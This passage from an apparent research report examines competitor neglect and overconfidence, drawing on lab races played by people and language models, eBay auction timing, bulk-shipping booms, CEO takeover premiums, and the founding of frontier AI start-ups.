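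A short instruction could outweigh all of these effects. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results therefore show how a model plays under a particular prompt rather than a fixed attitude to safety.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the state of the race after another move only 22 per cent of the time.

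The researchers also tried races with three, four and five companies, which nobody has yet run with people. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew, but the payoffs and prompts also changed, so these results do not isolate the effect of adding rivals.

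*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, in which six AI developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Language models can make the budget decisions. The researchers used the simulation to study how benchmarks should be designed, not how rivalry affects spending on safety.

### How the race differs from frontier AI

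The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were volunteers from an online platform who played for about 20 minutes, for a £2 prize that was no larger than their fixed fee. Executives with billions of dollars at stake might think harder about a rival's next move, or feel more pressure to match it. Most executives also have more than one serious rival to watch, whereas each player had a single opponent and the two could respond to each other's moves.

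A setback in the game also hurt only the player who caused it, so players never had to weigh their own gain against harm to the public. That may have made them more willing to rush than if other people's safety had been at stake. And because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher pay for Unsafe moves at no risk. AI developers that are behind still face risk, since their models can cause accidents too.

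In the experiment, players saw their rival's exact position, latest choice and accumulated risk after every round. A developer usually cannot see how much testing a competitor skipped to release a model, so it may respond to a shortcut that the competitor never took. Because the experiment never gave players false information about their rivals, it cannot show how often that would happen.

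## Field studies: crowding and overinvestment in other industries

Economists can rarely ask companies what they believed about their rivals when they entered a market or built new capacity, so they infer those beliefs from results. If companies overlook their rivals, they will crowd into the markets that look best and predictably earn less there than they could have earned elsewhere. Low earnings don't prove neglect, because a company may accept them in return for lower costs or less risk. The clearest evidence comes from online auctions and cargo shipping, where researchers could test several such explanations.

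### Too many auctions in the evening

Simonsohn (2010), in *eBay's Crowded Evenings*, studied 14,973 auctions of popular DVDs from October 2002. More than 60 per cent of winning bids arrived in an auction's last three hours, so a seller whose auction ended at 8 p.m. sold mainly to people online that evening. Each part of the day was in effect a separate market for the same product.

Buyers placed 25 per cent of their bids between 5 and 9 p.m. Pacific time, but 37.6 per cent of auctions ended in those hours. This crowding cost sellers money. Single films were about 13 percentage points more likely to sell in auctions ending around noon than in those ending around 8 p.m., and they sold for 38 cents more, on an average price of about $10. Box sets were 5 percentage points more likely to sell around noon and sold for $3.40 more.

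Visits to Amazon, where shoppers had no auctions to time, rose and fell in almost the same daily pattern as eBay bids, which suggests that buyers were not just following sellers into the evening. By default, eBay ended an auction at the hour when the seller had listed it, but sellers who paid ten cents to choose another time picked the peak even more often, for 48 per cent of their auctions. This suggests that sellers did not crowd into the peak merely because they gave the time no thought. Convenience does not explain the choice of those who paid, since they could list whenever they liked. Only 1.6 per cent of auctions used this option, but experienced sellers also favoured the peak more than new ones did, and shops crowded into it as much as everyone else.

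Advice books for eBay sellers are the closest evidence of what sellers believed. Of the 26 that Simonsohn's assistant checked, 14 recommended auction ending times based only on the number of buyers, and only two took competing sellers into account.

One copy of a DVD is much like another, so overplacement is an unlikely explanation. The sellers seem to have overlooked how many others would choose the same hours. Players in the laboratory entry games mostly avoided this error, but they were given information about capacity and past entry that eBay sellers had to work out for themselves.

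Sellers could make this mistake even if they thought about their rivals. Suppose 60 per cent of buyers shop in the evening, so prices are equal all day if 60 per cent of sellers choose the evening too. If 30 per cent of sellers pick a time at random, half of them choose the evening. Another 50 per cent expect their rivals to choose at random, which would leave too few sellers in the evening, so they all choose it. The evening then has 65 per cent of sellers, even if the remaining 20 per cent foresee the crowd and stay away. Simonsohn uses a model of this kind, in which people expect others to reason less carefully than they do.

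Selling a DVD is a small decision that people make repeatedly, unlike founding a company. Simonsohn expects more competitor neglect among people who enter a market only once or twice, and less among large companies that make the same decision often, such as restaurant chains choosing new locations. Frontier AI developers are large, but they enter the field only once.

### Ordering ships in a boom

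Shipowners have far more at stake and wait much longer for results. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) studied the ships that carry iron ore, coal and grain, using monthly data from 1976 to 2011. Hundreds of companies own such ships, and none has more than a few per cent of the fleet. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to arrive, so shipping rates can soar when trade suddenly grows.

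In 2001 an owner could lease out a five-year-old, medium-sized ship for $5,325 a day or sell it for $14 million. By December 2007 the rate was $61,000 a day and the price was $89 million. Orders for new ships rose from less than 10 per cent of the existing fleet in December 2001 to more than 75 per cent in August 2008. By 2011 rates and prices had almost returned to their 2001 levels.

Greenwood and Hanson found that buying a ship during a boom was much less profitable than buying one at other times. A boom and bust can happen without any mistakes, but if owners had foreseen that new ships would bring rates down, they would have paid only a little more for a ship during a boom, and buying one then would have been as profitable as at any other time. When earnings were one standard deviation higher, the average return was 8.8 percentage points lower over the next year and 16.7 points lower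 over two years. A rise of one standard deviation in new orders predicted a return 11.2 points lower over one year. At the peak in November 2007, past patterns implied that a buyer would do 41 per cent worse over the next year than with a safe government bond, and buyers actually did 75 per cent worse.

High earnings predicted more volatile earnings and prices, so investors who bought ships in a boom were accepting lower returns for more risk. Safety therefore doesn't explain why they would knowingly accept those returns. Controlling for stock market conditions made little difference.

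Owners may also have judged sensibly and been unlucky. China's demand for iron ore grew enormously after 2003, and nobody could be sure how long that would last. The pattern remained when Greenwood and Hanson left out the years from 2006 to 2010, so it does not depend on the largest boom. Still, bad luck is hard to rule out completely because 35 years of data contain only a few shipping cycles.

### How much of their rivals' response owners foresaw

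In Greenwood and Hanson's model, owners can misjudge both demand and one another. The rate for leasing a ship is

H = A − BQ,

where A is demand, Q is the size of the fleet and B is how much each extra ship lowers the rate. After a surge, a fraction ρ of the extra demand remains a year later, but owners may believe that fraction is larger than it is. They may also expect the fleet to grow by only θ times as much as it will. If θ is 1, they foresee their rivals' response fully, and if it is 0, they expect no response at all.

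For example, suppose each ship earns $6 million a year and every 100 new ships reduce that by $1 million. If owners order 400 ships in total but θ is 0.5, each owner expects only 200 to arrive. They expect to earn $4 million per ship and end up with $2 million.

Greenwood and Hanson estimated θ at 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.76. They estimated that ρ was 0.68 but that owners believed it was 0.80. At those values, 31 per cent of the extra demand from a surge would remain after three years, but owners would expect 51 per cent. Together, the two errors lead owners to expect high earnings to last about nine years, when they actually last less than five.

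The two errors have different effects, so the researchers could estimate them separately. Owners who expected demand to last too long but foresaw their rivals' orders would not overpay by much, because they would know that new ships would soon bring rates down. High earnings would then be the main predictor of poor returns, and at the same level of earnings, returns would be better after a year with more orders. If owners' only error was overlooking their rivals, high orders would predict poor returns, and earnings would add no further information. In the data, high earnings and high orders each predicted lower returns, which the model can reproduce only if owners make both errors. Greenwood and Hanson's 2015 journal version also concluded that modest errors in expectations can cause very large swings in prices and investment.

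In the early 1980s, many shipowners ordered ships during a slump because they expected trade to recover. It did recover in 1984, but they had underestimated how many ships other owners would order. So many new ships arrived that rates hardly rose, and the slump continued until mid-1986. Owners do not always repeat this mistake, since high rates around 1990 did not lead to heavy ordering.

The estimate of θ measures owners' beliefs only indirectly. As Greenwood and Hanson point out, the same equations describe owners who forecast their rivals' orders correctly but underestimate how far extra ships will push rates down. Knowing how many ships rivals had ordered would not help those owners. The broker Clarkson has provided monthly figures on all outstanding orders since 1996, and the largest boom came after that. But those figures leave out orders that rivals have yet to place, so owners could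 still have overlooked those future orders.

### Competitive and concentrated industries

Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips looked for similar patterns across American industries in *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts* (2010). In competitive industries, high share prices, heavy investment and large amounts of new financing preceded sharply lower cash flows and poor stock returns. These relationships were weak in concentrated industries, where a few companies dominate.

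The poor stock returns are better evidence of a mistake than the lower cash flows, which new competition should cause even if nobody made a mistake. Investors who had foreseen the competition would have paid less for the shares. Analysts' forecasts for competitive industries were also too optimistic when share prices were high. Hoberg and Phillips concluded that people in these industries do not fully allow for the effect of competition on profits.

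Frontier AI has few developers, so it resembles a concentrated industry, where this study's findings would suggest less competitor neglect. But a field with few leading companies may still be easy for others to join. For example, many developers released models that outperformed the original GPT-4 within two years of its release.

### What founders expect and where they start

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Of these, 81 per cent put their chance of success at 70 per cent or more, and 33 per cent were certain they would succeed. They were less optimistic about other businesses like their own, which suggests overplacement as well as general optimism.

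Even if everyone else in the survey had given themselves no chance, the average estimate would be about 67 per cent, so at least two-thirds of the owners would have had to succeed for the group's estimates to be right. Whether that many did depends on what they meant by success, since staying open is easier than earning a good return. The owners had also committed themselves by the time they answered, and people may become more confident after making a decision. The survey is good evidence that founders are confident, but weaker evidence that overconfidence made them enter.

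Cain and colleagues compared 118 American industries to see whether their laboratory finding, that people crowd into easy contests, also holds in real markets. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries. The industries that people found easier to understand had higher rates of new companies relative to existing ones. For every 10,000 existing restaurants and bars, 446 new ones opened each year, compared with 130 for livestock farms.

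There were many exceptions. People rated metal mining among the hardest industries, yet its entry rate of 426 was higher than the 396 for food stores, which they rated easiest. An industry may also seem easy because many people start businesses in it. The data cover which industries companies entered but not whether they lost money, so they cannot establish excess entry.

### Too little entry, and assets that outlast their owners

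In *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007), Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller questioned whether the internet boom of the late 1990s, a standard example of excess entry, had too many entrants. They studied internet companies that had sought venture capital and found that nearly half were still operating about five years later, a survival rate at least as good as in other new industries. They argued that investors had put too much faith in "Get Big Fast", the strategy of trying to win a market by being the first to reach a large scale, and so backed a few very expensive ventures and overlooked many small ones that could have made a modest profit.

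A company can survive without earning back what its founders and investors put in, so the finding does not rule out excess entry in the private sense. It does suggest that a boom can bring too much money into large ventures and too little into small ones. A company that grows quickly to get ahead of its rivals is aware of them, but it may overlook how many are following the same strategy.

Overbuilding can also benefit society while ruining investors. Cain and colleagues mention the fibre-optic cable that companies laid during the internet boom, far more than demand then justified. The cables outlasted many of those companies, and later internet services could use them cheaply. Because the money could have paid for other things, the original investment was worthwhile for society only if the cables' later value exceeded the cost of laying them so early.

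If AI investments failed, their buildings and power connections could serve other users for decades, and published research would remain useful. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so their owners would have to find new users for them quickly. Cheap second-hand chips would also lower the cost of entry for new developers.

### How AI investment compares with shipping

Shipping resembles the construction of AI data centres more than it resembles the training of models:

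| | Bulk ships | AI data centres | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 18 to 36 months | Often one to three years | Months |
| Time until results are clear | Years | Years | Weeks for quality, often years for profit |
| Visibility of rivals' plans | Monthly figures on all orders | Partial, through announcements and construction | Poor until release |
| Useful life | About 25 years | A few years for chips, decades for buildings | Often months at the frontier |

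Long construction times make neglect more likely. Many companies can respond to the same shortage before any of the new capacity opens, and each has to decide without seeing the effect of the others' decisions. Data centres have this problem, although xAI converted a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. Developers get faster feedback on their models, which should help them correct overplacement.

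A developer can more easily misjudge its rivals when their plans are secret. Large data centres are hard to miss once construction begins, but plans for new models are much harder to see. Announcements may include projects that are never built, so a developer that believes all of them will overestimate its rivals. Public information is also not enough to prevent overinvestment. Shipowners kept ordering in 2008 even though they could see that outstanding orders exceeded three-quarters of the fleet.

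A glut of chips should be shorter than a glut of ships, because surplus chips soon become uneconomic, while surplus ships can compete for decades unless their owners scrap them. Developers also have to decide every few years whether to buy more chips, which gives them more chances to learn from a mistake. But each mistake can cost them more of their investment, because they have less time to earn it back.

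In Greenwood and Hanson's model, competitor neglect does the most damage when customers barely respond to lower prices. If a 10 per cent cut in shipping rates brings in only 2 per cent more cargo, owners would have to cut rates by almost 40 per cent to fill 10 per cent more ships. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues' preliminary estimate was that AI use grows roughly in proportion to price cuts. If so, developers could fill 10 per cent more capacity by cutting prices about 9 per cent, and overbuilding by a given percentage would hurt them much less than shipowners.

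Frontier developers also have few rivals and know most of them by name, which should make those rivals harder to overlook than hundreds of small shipowners. But AI models differ from one another more than ships of the same type, which are nearly interchangeable. A shipowner has little reason to expect its ship to attract cargo when others stand empty, whereas a developer can know about every rival's data centre and still expect customers to prefer its own model.

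## Overconfident chief executives and the prices they pay for companies

The price a company pays for another gives some idea of what the buyer thought the target was worth, so researchers have used takeovers since the 1980s to study overconfidence among chief executives. Executives who seem unusually sure of themselves buy companies more often, and investors view their purchases less favorably. Most of this evidence concerns executives' opinions of their own abilities and companies, not of their rivals. The usual ways of measuring overconfidence also barely work for AI developers.

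### The hubris hypothesis

Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, asked what would follow if stock market prices were about right. Shareholders will not sell for less than the market price, so a buyer who values the company below that price drops the idea, and outsiders never hear of it. Only a buyer with a higher valuation bids. If the market is right, that valuation is a mistake, and the buyer wastes the takeover premium, which is the amount it pays above the pre-bid market price.

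Suppose a company has a market value of $10 billion and is worth exactly that to any owner. Three potential buyers value it at $7 billion, $11 billion and $12 billion. Their average is correct, so the buyers as a group have no bias. But the first never bids, and the other two raise their offers until the price passes $11 billion, when the second drops out. The buyer with the largest overestimate wins and pays about 10 per cent more than the company is worth, while believing it has paid about $1 billion less than the company is worth.

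A more careful buyer would ask why two informed rivals and the stock market all put the value lower, and reduce its own estimate. Hubris is the failure to make this correction. Roll described it as "the overbearing presumption of bidders that their valuations are correct" (quoted in *Acquisition Premia*, a study of what determines premiums). It resembles competitor neglect, because the winner ignores the information in its rivals' lower bids. But a bidder with no rivals can make the same mistake by trusting its own valuation over the market's.

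A premium does not prove that the buyer made a mistake, because a merger can create value, for example by removing duplicated costs. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) includes such gains in a model of competing bidders. Suppose the $10 billion company would be worth $13 billion to one buyer and $11 billion to another, whose overconfident chief executive thinks it would be worth $15 billion. The overconfident buyer wins at $13 billion and overpays by $2 billion. If the other buyer could pay only $10.5 billion, the overconfident buyer would win at that price and gain $0.5 billion. Whether overconfidence causes a loss therefore depends on how much the next-highest bidder can pay.

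An overconfident buyer can also lose the auction. Suppose the buyer has a market value of $20 billion and no cash, and its chief executive thinks it is worth $30 billion. Paying in shares seems expensive to her because she thinks the market underprices them. Under Malmendier and Tate's formula, she would pay up to $15 billion in cash if the company had it, but would offer shares with a market value of only about $10.3 billion.

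### Press praise and premiums

Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick tested Roll's idea in 1997 on 106 large acquisitions. They used three signs of hubris: the buyer's recent performance, recent media praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's pay relative to the company's other executives, which they took as a sign of self-importance. Each of these, and a combined score, was strongly associated with higher premiums. According to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, each highly favourable article added 4.8 per cent, or $48 million on a billion-dollar purchase. That figure is second-hand, and it cannot hold for large numbers of articles, because 50 of them would imply paying more than three times the market price.

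The association was stronger where the board was poorly placed to object because it included many of the company's own executives or was chaired by the chief executive. On average, the buyers' shareholders lost money after an acquisition, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger and the premium was higher.

Praise might instead reflect skill, since a talented executive would attract favourable articles and could reasonably pay more for a company that she knew how to improve. The shareholders' losses in Hayward and Hambrick's sample are evidence against this explanation, but press coverage is not always a bad sign. *Is More News Good News?* (Nguyen, 2014) found that companies whose chief executives received the most coverage earned abnormal stock returns 8 percentage points a year higher than those whose chief executives received the least. The gap was 7 points for positive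 coverage.

*Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) found that celebrity chief executives tend to pay smaller premiums, but that they pay larger ones when their company's performance has differed from the industry average. This does not directly contradict Hayward and Hambrick, because celebrity is not the same as praise. But it makes press coverage a doubtful guide to the confidence of AI executives, who would get a lot of attention whatever their temperament because of the technology they sell.

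### Options held too long

Malmendier and Tate looked at how chief executives handled their own stock options. Companies often pay chief executives partly in these options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. An ordinary investor has good reason to wait before using an option, but a chief executive's job, reputation and savings already depend on one company. Once the share price has risen far enough, a cautious executive should use her options and sell the shares to spread her risk. One who keeps waiting may expect the price to rise further under her leadership.

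In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) applied three versions of this idea to data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

| Measure | Behaviour that counts as overconfident | Chief executives who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | At least twice, kept options past their fifth year although the share price was 67 per cent or more above the option's fixed price | 58 of 113 |
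| Longholder | Ever kept an option until its final year | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | Bought company shares in more years than they sold them, during their first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

The share of executives classed as overconfident ranges from 13 to 61 per cent depending on the measure, partly because each measure covers a different group. The measures also agree only weakly. Holder 67 had a correlation of 0.25 with Longholder and only 0.06 with Net Buyer, so there is little overlap between the people classed as overconfident under Holder 67 and under Net Buyer.

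In the model behind these tests, a chief executive overestimates the return on every investment by a proportion Δ. She should stop investing when another dollar would bring back only a dollar, but she continues until it would bring back only 1/(1 + Δ) dollars. If she overestimates returns by a quarter, her last dollar brings back 80 cents. She goes that far only if the company has enough cash or safe borrowing. If she has to sell shares she thinks are underpriced, she invests less, so her spending should depend on how much cash the company has. As predicted, executives who met the Holder 67 test invested about 23 cents more than their peers for each additional dollar of cash flow.

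OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars by selling shares. In this model, that is mild evidence that their executives do not think investors undervalue their companies, but not evidence that the valuations are right. If investors are as optimistic as an executive, she has no reason to avoid selling shares, and nothing in the model limits her spending.

### Who buys companies, and how investors react

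Malmendier and Tate's *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), the later version of the takeover paper, covered 394 of these companies. It used a stricter Longholder test, which counted only options that were at least 40 per cent in profit at the start of their final year. Companies led by Longholders made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or 16 per cent. The other companies did so in 343 of 3,249, or 11 per cent. The odds of an acquisition were therefore 65 per cent higher under a Longholder.

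Investors also liked these deals less. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares underperformed the market by an average of 0.90 per cent if a Longholder led the company and 0.12 per cent otherwise. Longholders made up about 11 per cent of chief executives but accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost around announcements.

The means of payment mattered even more than the type of executive. Among companies run by the other chief executives, the buyer's shares rose by 0.70 per cent after a cash bid and fell by 0.75 per cent after a bid that included shares. Investors may infer from an offer of shares that the buyer considers them overpriced, so a fall after an announcement does not always mean that the price of the target was too high. The change in share price also reflects a forecast that investors made within three days, and does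 not show how the merger turned out. Malmendier and Tate did not compare the premiums that the two groups paid, so their evidence for overpayment is indirect.

An executive who keeps her options because she has good news the market has not heard should profit by waiting. On average, the executives would have done no worse by using their options earlier and investing the money in an index of large American companies, and those who met the Holder 67 test beat that index only 46 per cent of the time. Malmendier and Tate also divided the Longholders into those who had gained by waiting and those who had lost. Only those who had lost were significantly more likely than other executives to buy companies, although the difference between the two groups of Longholders could have been due to chance.

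Other explanations fit less well than overconfidence. Longholders tended to avoid paying in shares, and executives who just enjoy risk would have no particular reason to do that. Executives who buy companies to increase their own power and pay, at their shareholders' expense, should want less of their own money in the company. Yet Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian found that chief executives often buy more of their company's stock in the run-up to an acquisition, according to Newswise's *Researchers link questionable mergers to CEO arrogance*. That suggests they believe in their deals. Malmendier and Tate could not fully rule out that boards pressured executives to hold options as a signal of confidence.

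Overconfidence is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the option test cannot show which kind. An executive may keep her options because she overestimates what her company will achieve or because she overrates herself relative to other managers. She may also have overlooked how many competitors would enter her market, which would make the company's prospects look better than they were, but nobody asked these executives about their competitors.

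### Newer data and other measures

*Behavioral CEOs*, a 2015 review by Malmendier and Tate, extended the option test to 2012 and classified about 40 per cent of chief executives as overconfident, compared with about 20 per cent in the older data. Executives may have become more confident during the long rise in share prices, but companies had also begun to grant many more options, which gave executives more chances to be classified as overconfident. The test should have identified the same people in two different databases, but the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.56. With one database, overconfident executives' investment still depended more on cash flow than that of other executives, though the effect was modest. With the other, which covered only the years from 2006, the effect was not significant.

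Premiums may also depend on the seller's confidence. John, Liu and Taffler (2010), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, studied how overconfident chief executives of target companies affect the premium, and called a deal between two overconfident executives a "perfect storm". A confident seller presumably holds out for more, so a high premium may not reflect the buyer's beliefs alone.

Malmendier and Tate warned that their test might become impractical because companies have been replacing options with grants of shares. They describe an alternative by Clemens Otto, which counts how often a company's earnings forecasts turn out too high. A single missed forecast could be bad luck, so the method needs a long series of them. Researchers could apply it to AI developers that regularly publish revenue targets or release dates, if they could separate sincere forecasts from salesmanship.

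In surveys over ten years, American chief financial officers gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the stock market's return. The return fell within those ranges only 36 per cent of the time. These executives were too certain about the market, but this does not necessarily mean they were too optimistic about their own companies.

### Overconfidence and innovation

The confidence that leads a chief executive to overpay for acquisitions may still benefit the company overall. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe used the option test to study 627 chief executives at 290 companies. Overconfident ones spent about 15 per cent more on research, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*, and their companies' patent counts, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were 25 to 35 per cent higher. In Galasso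 and Simcoe's theory, executives innovate to prove their ability, and overconfident ones try more often because they underestimate the chance of failure.

*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), by David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, reached similar conclusions for 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents and citations for a given research budget, though only in innovative industries. Their share prices were more volatile, but their sales, return on assets and market value relative to assets were no lower.

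These are correlations, and boards may choose confident leaders for companies that already have promising research. Patents are also a poor measure of the benefit to society. Galasso and Simcoe found a larger effect in more competitive industries, where companies are also most likely to duplicate one another's work. If two companies race to the same invention, the winner's patent gets all the citations, including those the loser would have received a few months later. Still, these findings weaken the case for treating an overconfident AI executive as a problem for investors. The same person might waste money on an acquisition but also support research that a more realistic executive would have cancelled.

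The board may affect whether a company benefits from an overconfident chief executive. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, found that overconfident chief executives produced the most breakthrough innovations under boards with both expertise and power. They produced fewer under powerful boards without expertise than under boards with little of either. An AI developer would therefore gain little from directors who could block a plan but could not judge the technology.

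### Founders who control the company

Most executives in these studies ran large, established companies and could lose their jobs if shareholders were dissatisfied. Control over frontier AI developers is more varied. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Hayward and Hambrick's results suggest that a chief executive whom the board cannot overrule is more likely to overpay.

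A founder with a large stake also has more to lose, which might encourage caution, but a large stake does not always prevent overpayment. In *What is the Price of Hubris?*, Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson estimated that the media company Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion when it won a contest for the film studio Paramount in 1994. Viacom's chief executive owned about three-quarters of the company, so he bore roughly $1.5 billion of the loss himself. He may have been overconfident, or he may have valued owning a film studio for reasons other than profit, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. They also showed that share prices can reveal an overpayment in only two types of takeover contest, even when both companies are publicly traded.

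The option test is of little use for founders. They mostly hold ordinary shares rather than options. These shares are hard to sell while a company is private, and a founder who sells them can lose control of it. Founders therefore normally keep their shares, whatever they believe about the company's future.

### Two purchases by AI developers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Scale was private, so it had no market price against which to measure a premium. Investors had valued it at $13.8 billion in May 2024, which would make the premium 110 per cent, but Scale had grown since. In early 2025 it was discussing a share sale at about $25 billion, which would make the premium 16 per cent. Even a recent funding round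 is a poor substitute for a market price, because the most enthusiastic investors set it and may themselves have overpaid.

Meta was also paying to hire people, as other large companies did in the licensing and hiring deals through which several start-ups stopped developing frontier models. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the $14.3 billion was for Wang and his colleagues. Google and OpenAI, which had been Scale's customers, soon moved to take their work elsewhere. We can't tell from the price whether Meta failed to foresee its rivals' response or expected to lose those customers and considered the deal worthwhile anyway.

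The stock market's reaction would not show whether investors thought Meta had overpaid. Even if they had thought it wasted the entire $14.3 billion, its shares should have fallen by only about 0.8 per cent, which is an ordinary day's movement. Malmendier and Tate included only purchases that gave the buyer at least 51 per cent of the target and were worth at least 5 per cent of the buyer's own value. Meta's purchase would meet neither condition, and its price was less than 1 per cent of Meta's market value.

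SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 was large enough to matter, but both companies were private and Elon Musk controlled both. SpaceX paid in shares, in a deal that valued it at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. That was an apparent premium of 9 per cent over the roughly $230 billion at which investors had valued xAI in January, but the deal also valued SpaceX above the $800 billion at which its shares had last sold, in December. At those earlier valuations, xAI would have made up 22 per cent of the combined company. Its owners received only 20 per cent, so by that measure SpaceX bought xAI at a discount.

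Common control of the buyer and the target makes the price even less informative. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion issues $250 billion of shares, valued at their price before the deal, to buy a company worth $200 billion. The target's owners receive a fifth of a combined company worth $1.2 trillion, or $240 billion, so they gain $40 billion at the expense of the buyer's existing shareholders. But a person who owned 40 per cent of each company would gain $16 billion as a seller and lose $16 billion as a buyer, and so could agree to the price without believing it was right.

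One cannot infer an executive's personality from a purchase. *Why narcissistic CEOs take bigger risks when business is booming*, from the Strategic Management Society, uses a luxury-goods executive's acquisitions to illustrate research on narcissism, but it quotes one of the researchers acknowledging that there is "no direct evidence" about the executive's personality. For AI developers, better evidence would come from the valuations their boards saw before a deal, including any estimate of how competitors would respond.

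## Which companies entered frontier AI, which left, and why

People who had recently worked at Google, Meta or OpenAI founded most of the start-ups that have entered frontier AI. They knew at least one rival from the inside, so ignorance of the competition cannot explain why they entered. But they may not have expected so many others to leave the same companies and found start-ups too.

### Who entered

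The table covers the main start-ups and leaves out the AI divisions of established companies such as Meta and Alibaba. The entries for the leaders are based on *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models nearly level in November. Most of the other entries are based on *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 post for investors that lists the developers training models on a large scale.

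| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Stated reason for entering | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | University research, video games | To "solve intelligence" | Part of Google since 2014 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, Stripe, Y Combinator | To develop AI for everyone's benefit | Joint leader |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | To make safety central to frontier research | Joint leader |
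| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | To build open models in Europe | Large-scale developer, behind the leaders |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, Tesla | To understand the universe | Part of SpaceX, back in contention |
| Moonshot | 2023 | A Chinese software start-up | To reach AGI | Large-scale developer with open weights |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | A Chinese hedge fund | To reach AGI through open research | Large-scale developer with open weights |
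| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, Apple | To build safe superintelligence and nothing else | No public model by late August |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | To build AI that people can adapt | One open-weight model, below the best |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | Google DeepMind | To reach superintelligence with methods that mastered games | Still recruiting its senior team in September |
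| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | To solve problems in science and engineering | 43 staff, running experiments |

Eight of these eleven companies had a founder from Google, DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI. The newest companies have similar founders. David Silver started Ineffable Intelligence after leading DeepMind's work on game-playing AI (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Discovery Loop's four founders were all senior AI figures at Google (Stanciuc 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Mirendil launched in June 2026, and its chief executive once helped to lead a DeepMind team (Rojas 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*).

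Google has invested in Mirendil, and its parent, Alphabet, has invested in Discovery Loop, so at least one incumbent is paying attention to new entrants.

新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the investment firm Leonis Capital, counts 119 "neolabs" that investors have backed since 2024. Neolabs put research before products, and most of the 119 have no revenue yet. The count includes companies working on robots and scientific discovery, so only some of them compete directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

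### What founders said about their rivals

OpenAI's founders named no competitor when they announced the company in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI might arrive unpredictably, that the world should then have a leading research institution that put everyone's interests above its own, and that OpenAI would "freely collaborate" with others.

Their private emails, many of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, are quite different. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought that many of the top 50 or so researchers would join, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Fortune (2024) reported that before the launch, Musk objected to announcing $100 million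 in funding because it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited.

OpenAI's founders did not neglect their competitors, although their announcement alone would suggest that they did. Announcements are therefore weak evidence of competitor neglect at the other companies in the table whose internal emails have not been published. In his post for Discovery Loop, Dean emphasizes the quality of the team, which includes three winners of a major computing prize, and says that the company hires people who "collaborate rather than compete". Founders would be expected to write this in a funding announcement, whatever they say to one another about Google.

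Published texts can also change. In 2015, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* both quoted OpenAI's aim of distributing AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now reads only "as possible".

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction, according to Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic publicly argues that others will build powerful models anyway, so it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. Altman wrote something similar about Google six years before Anthropic was founded.

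In 2016, Elon Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He left OpenAI's board in early 2018, after proposing to merge OpenAI into Tesla, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In April 2023, a month after founding xAI, he said on television that he was starting late but would try to create a third option alongside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership.

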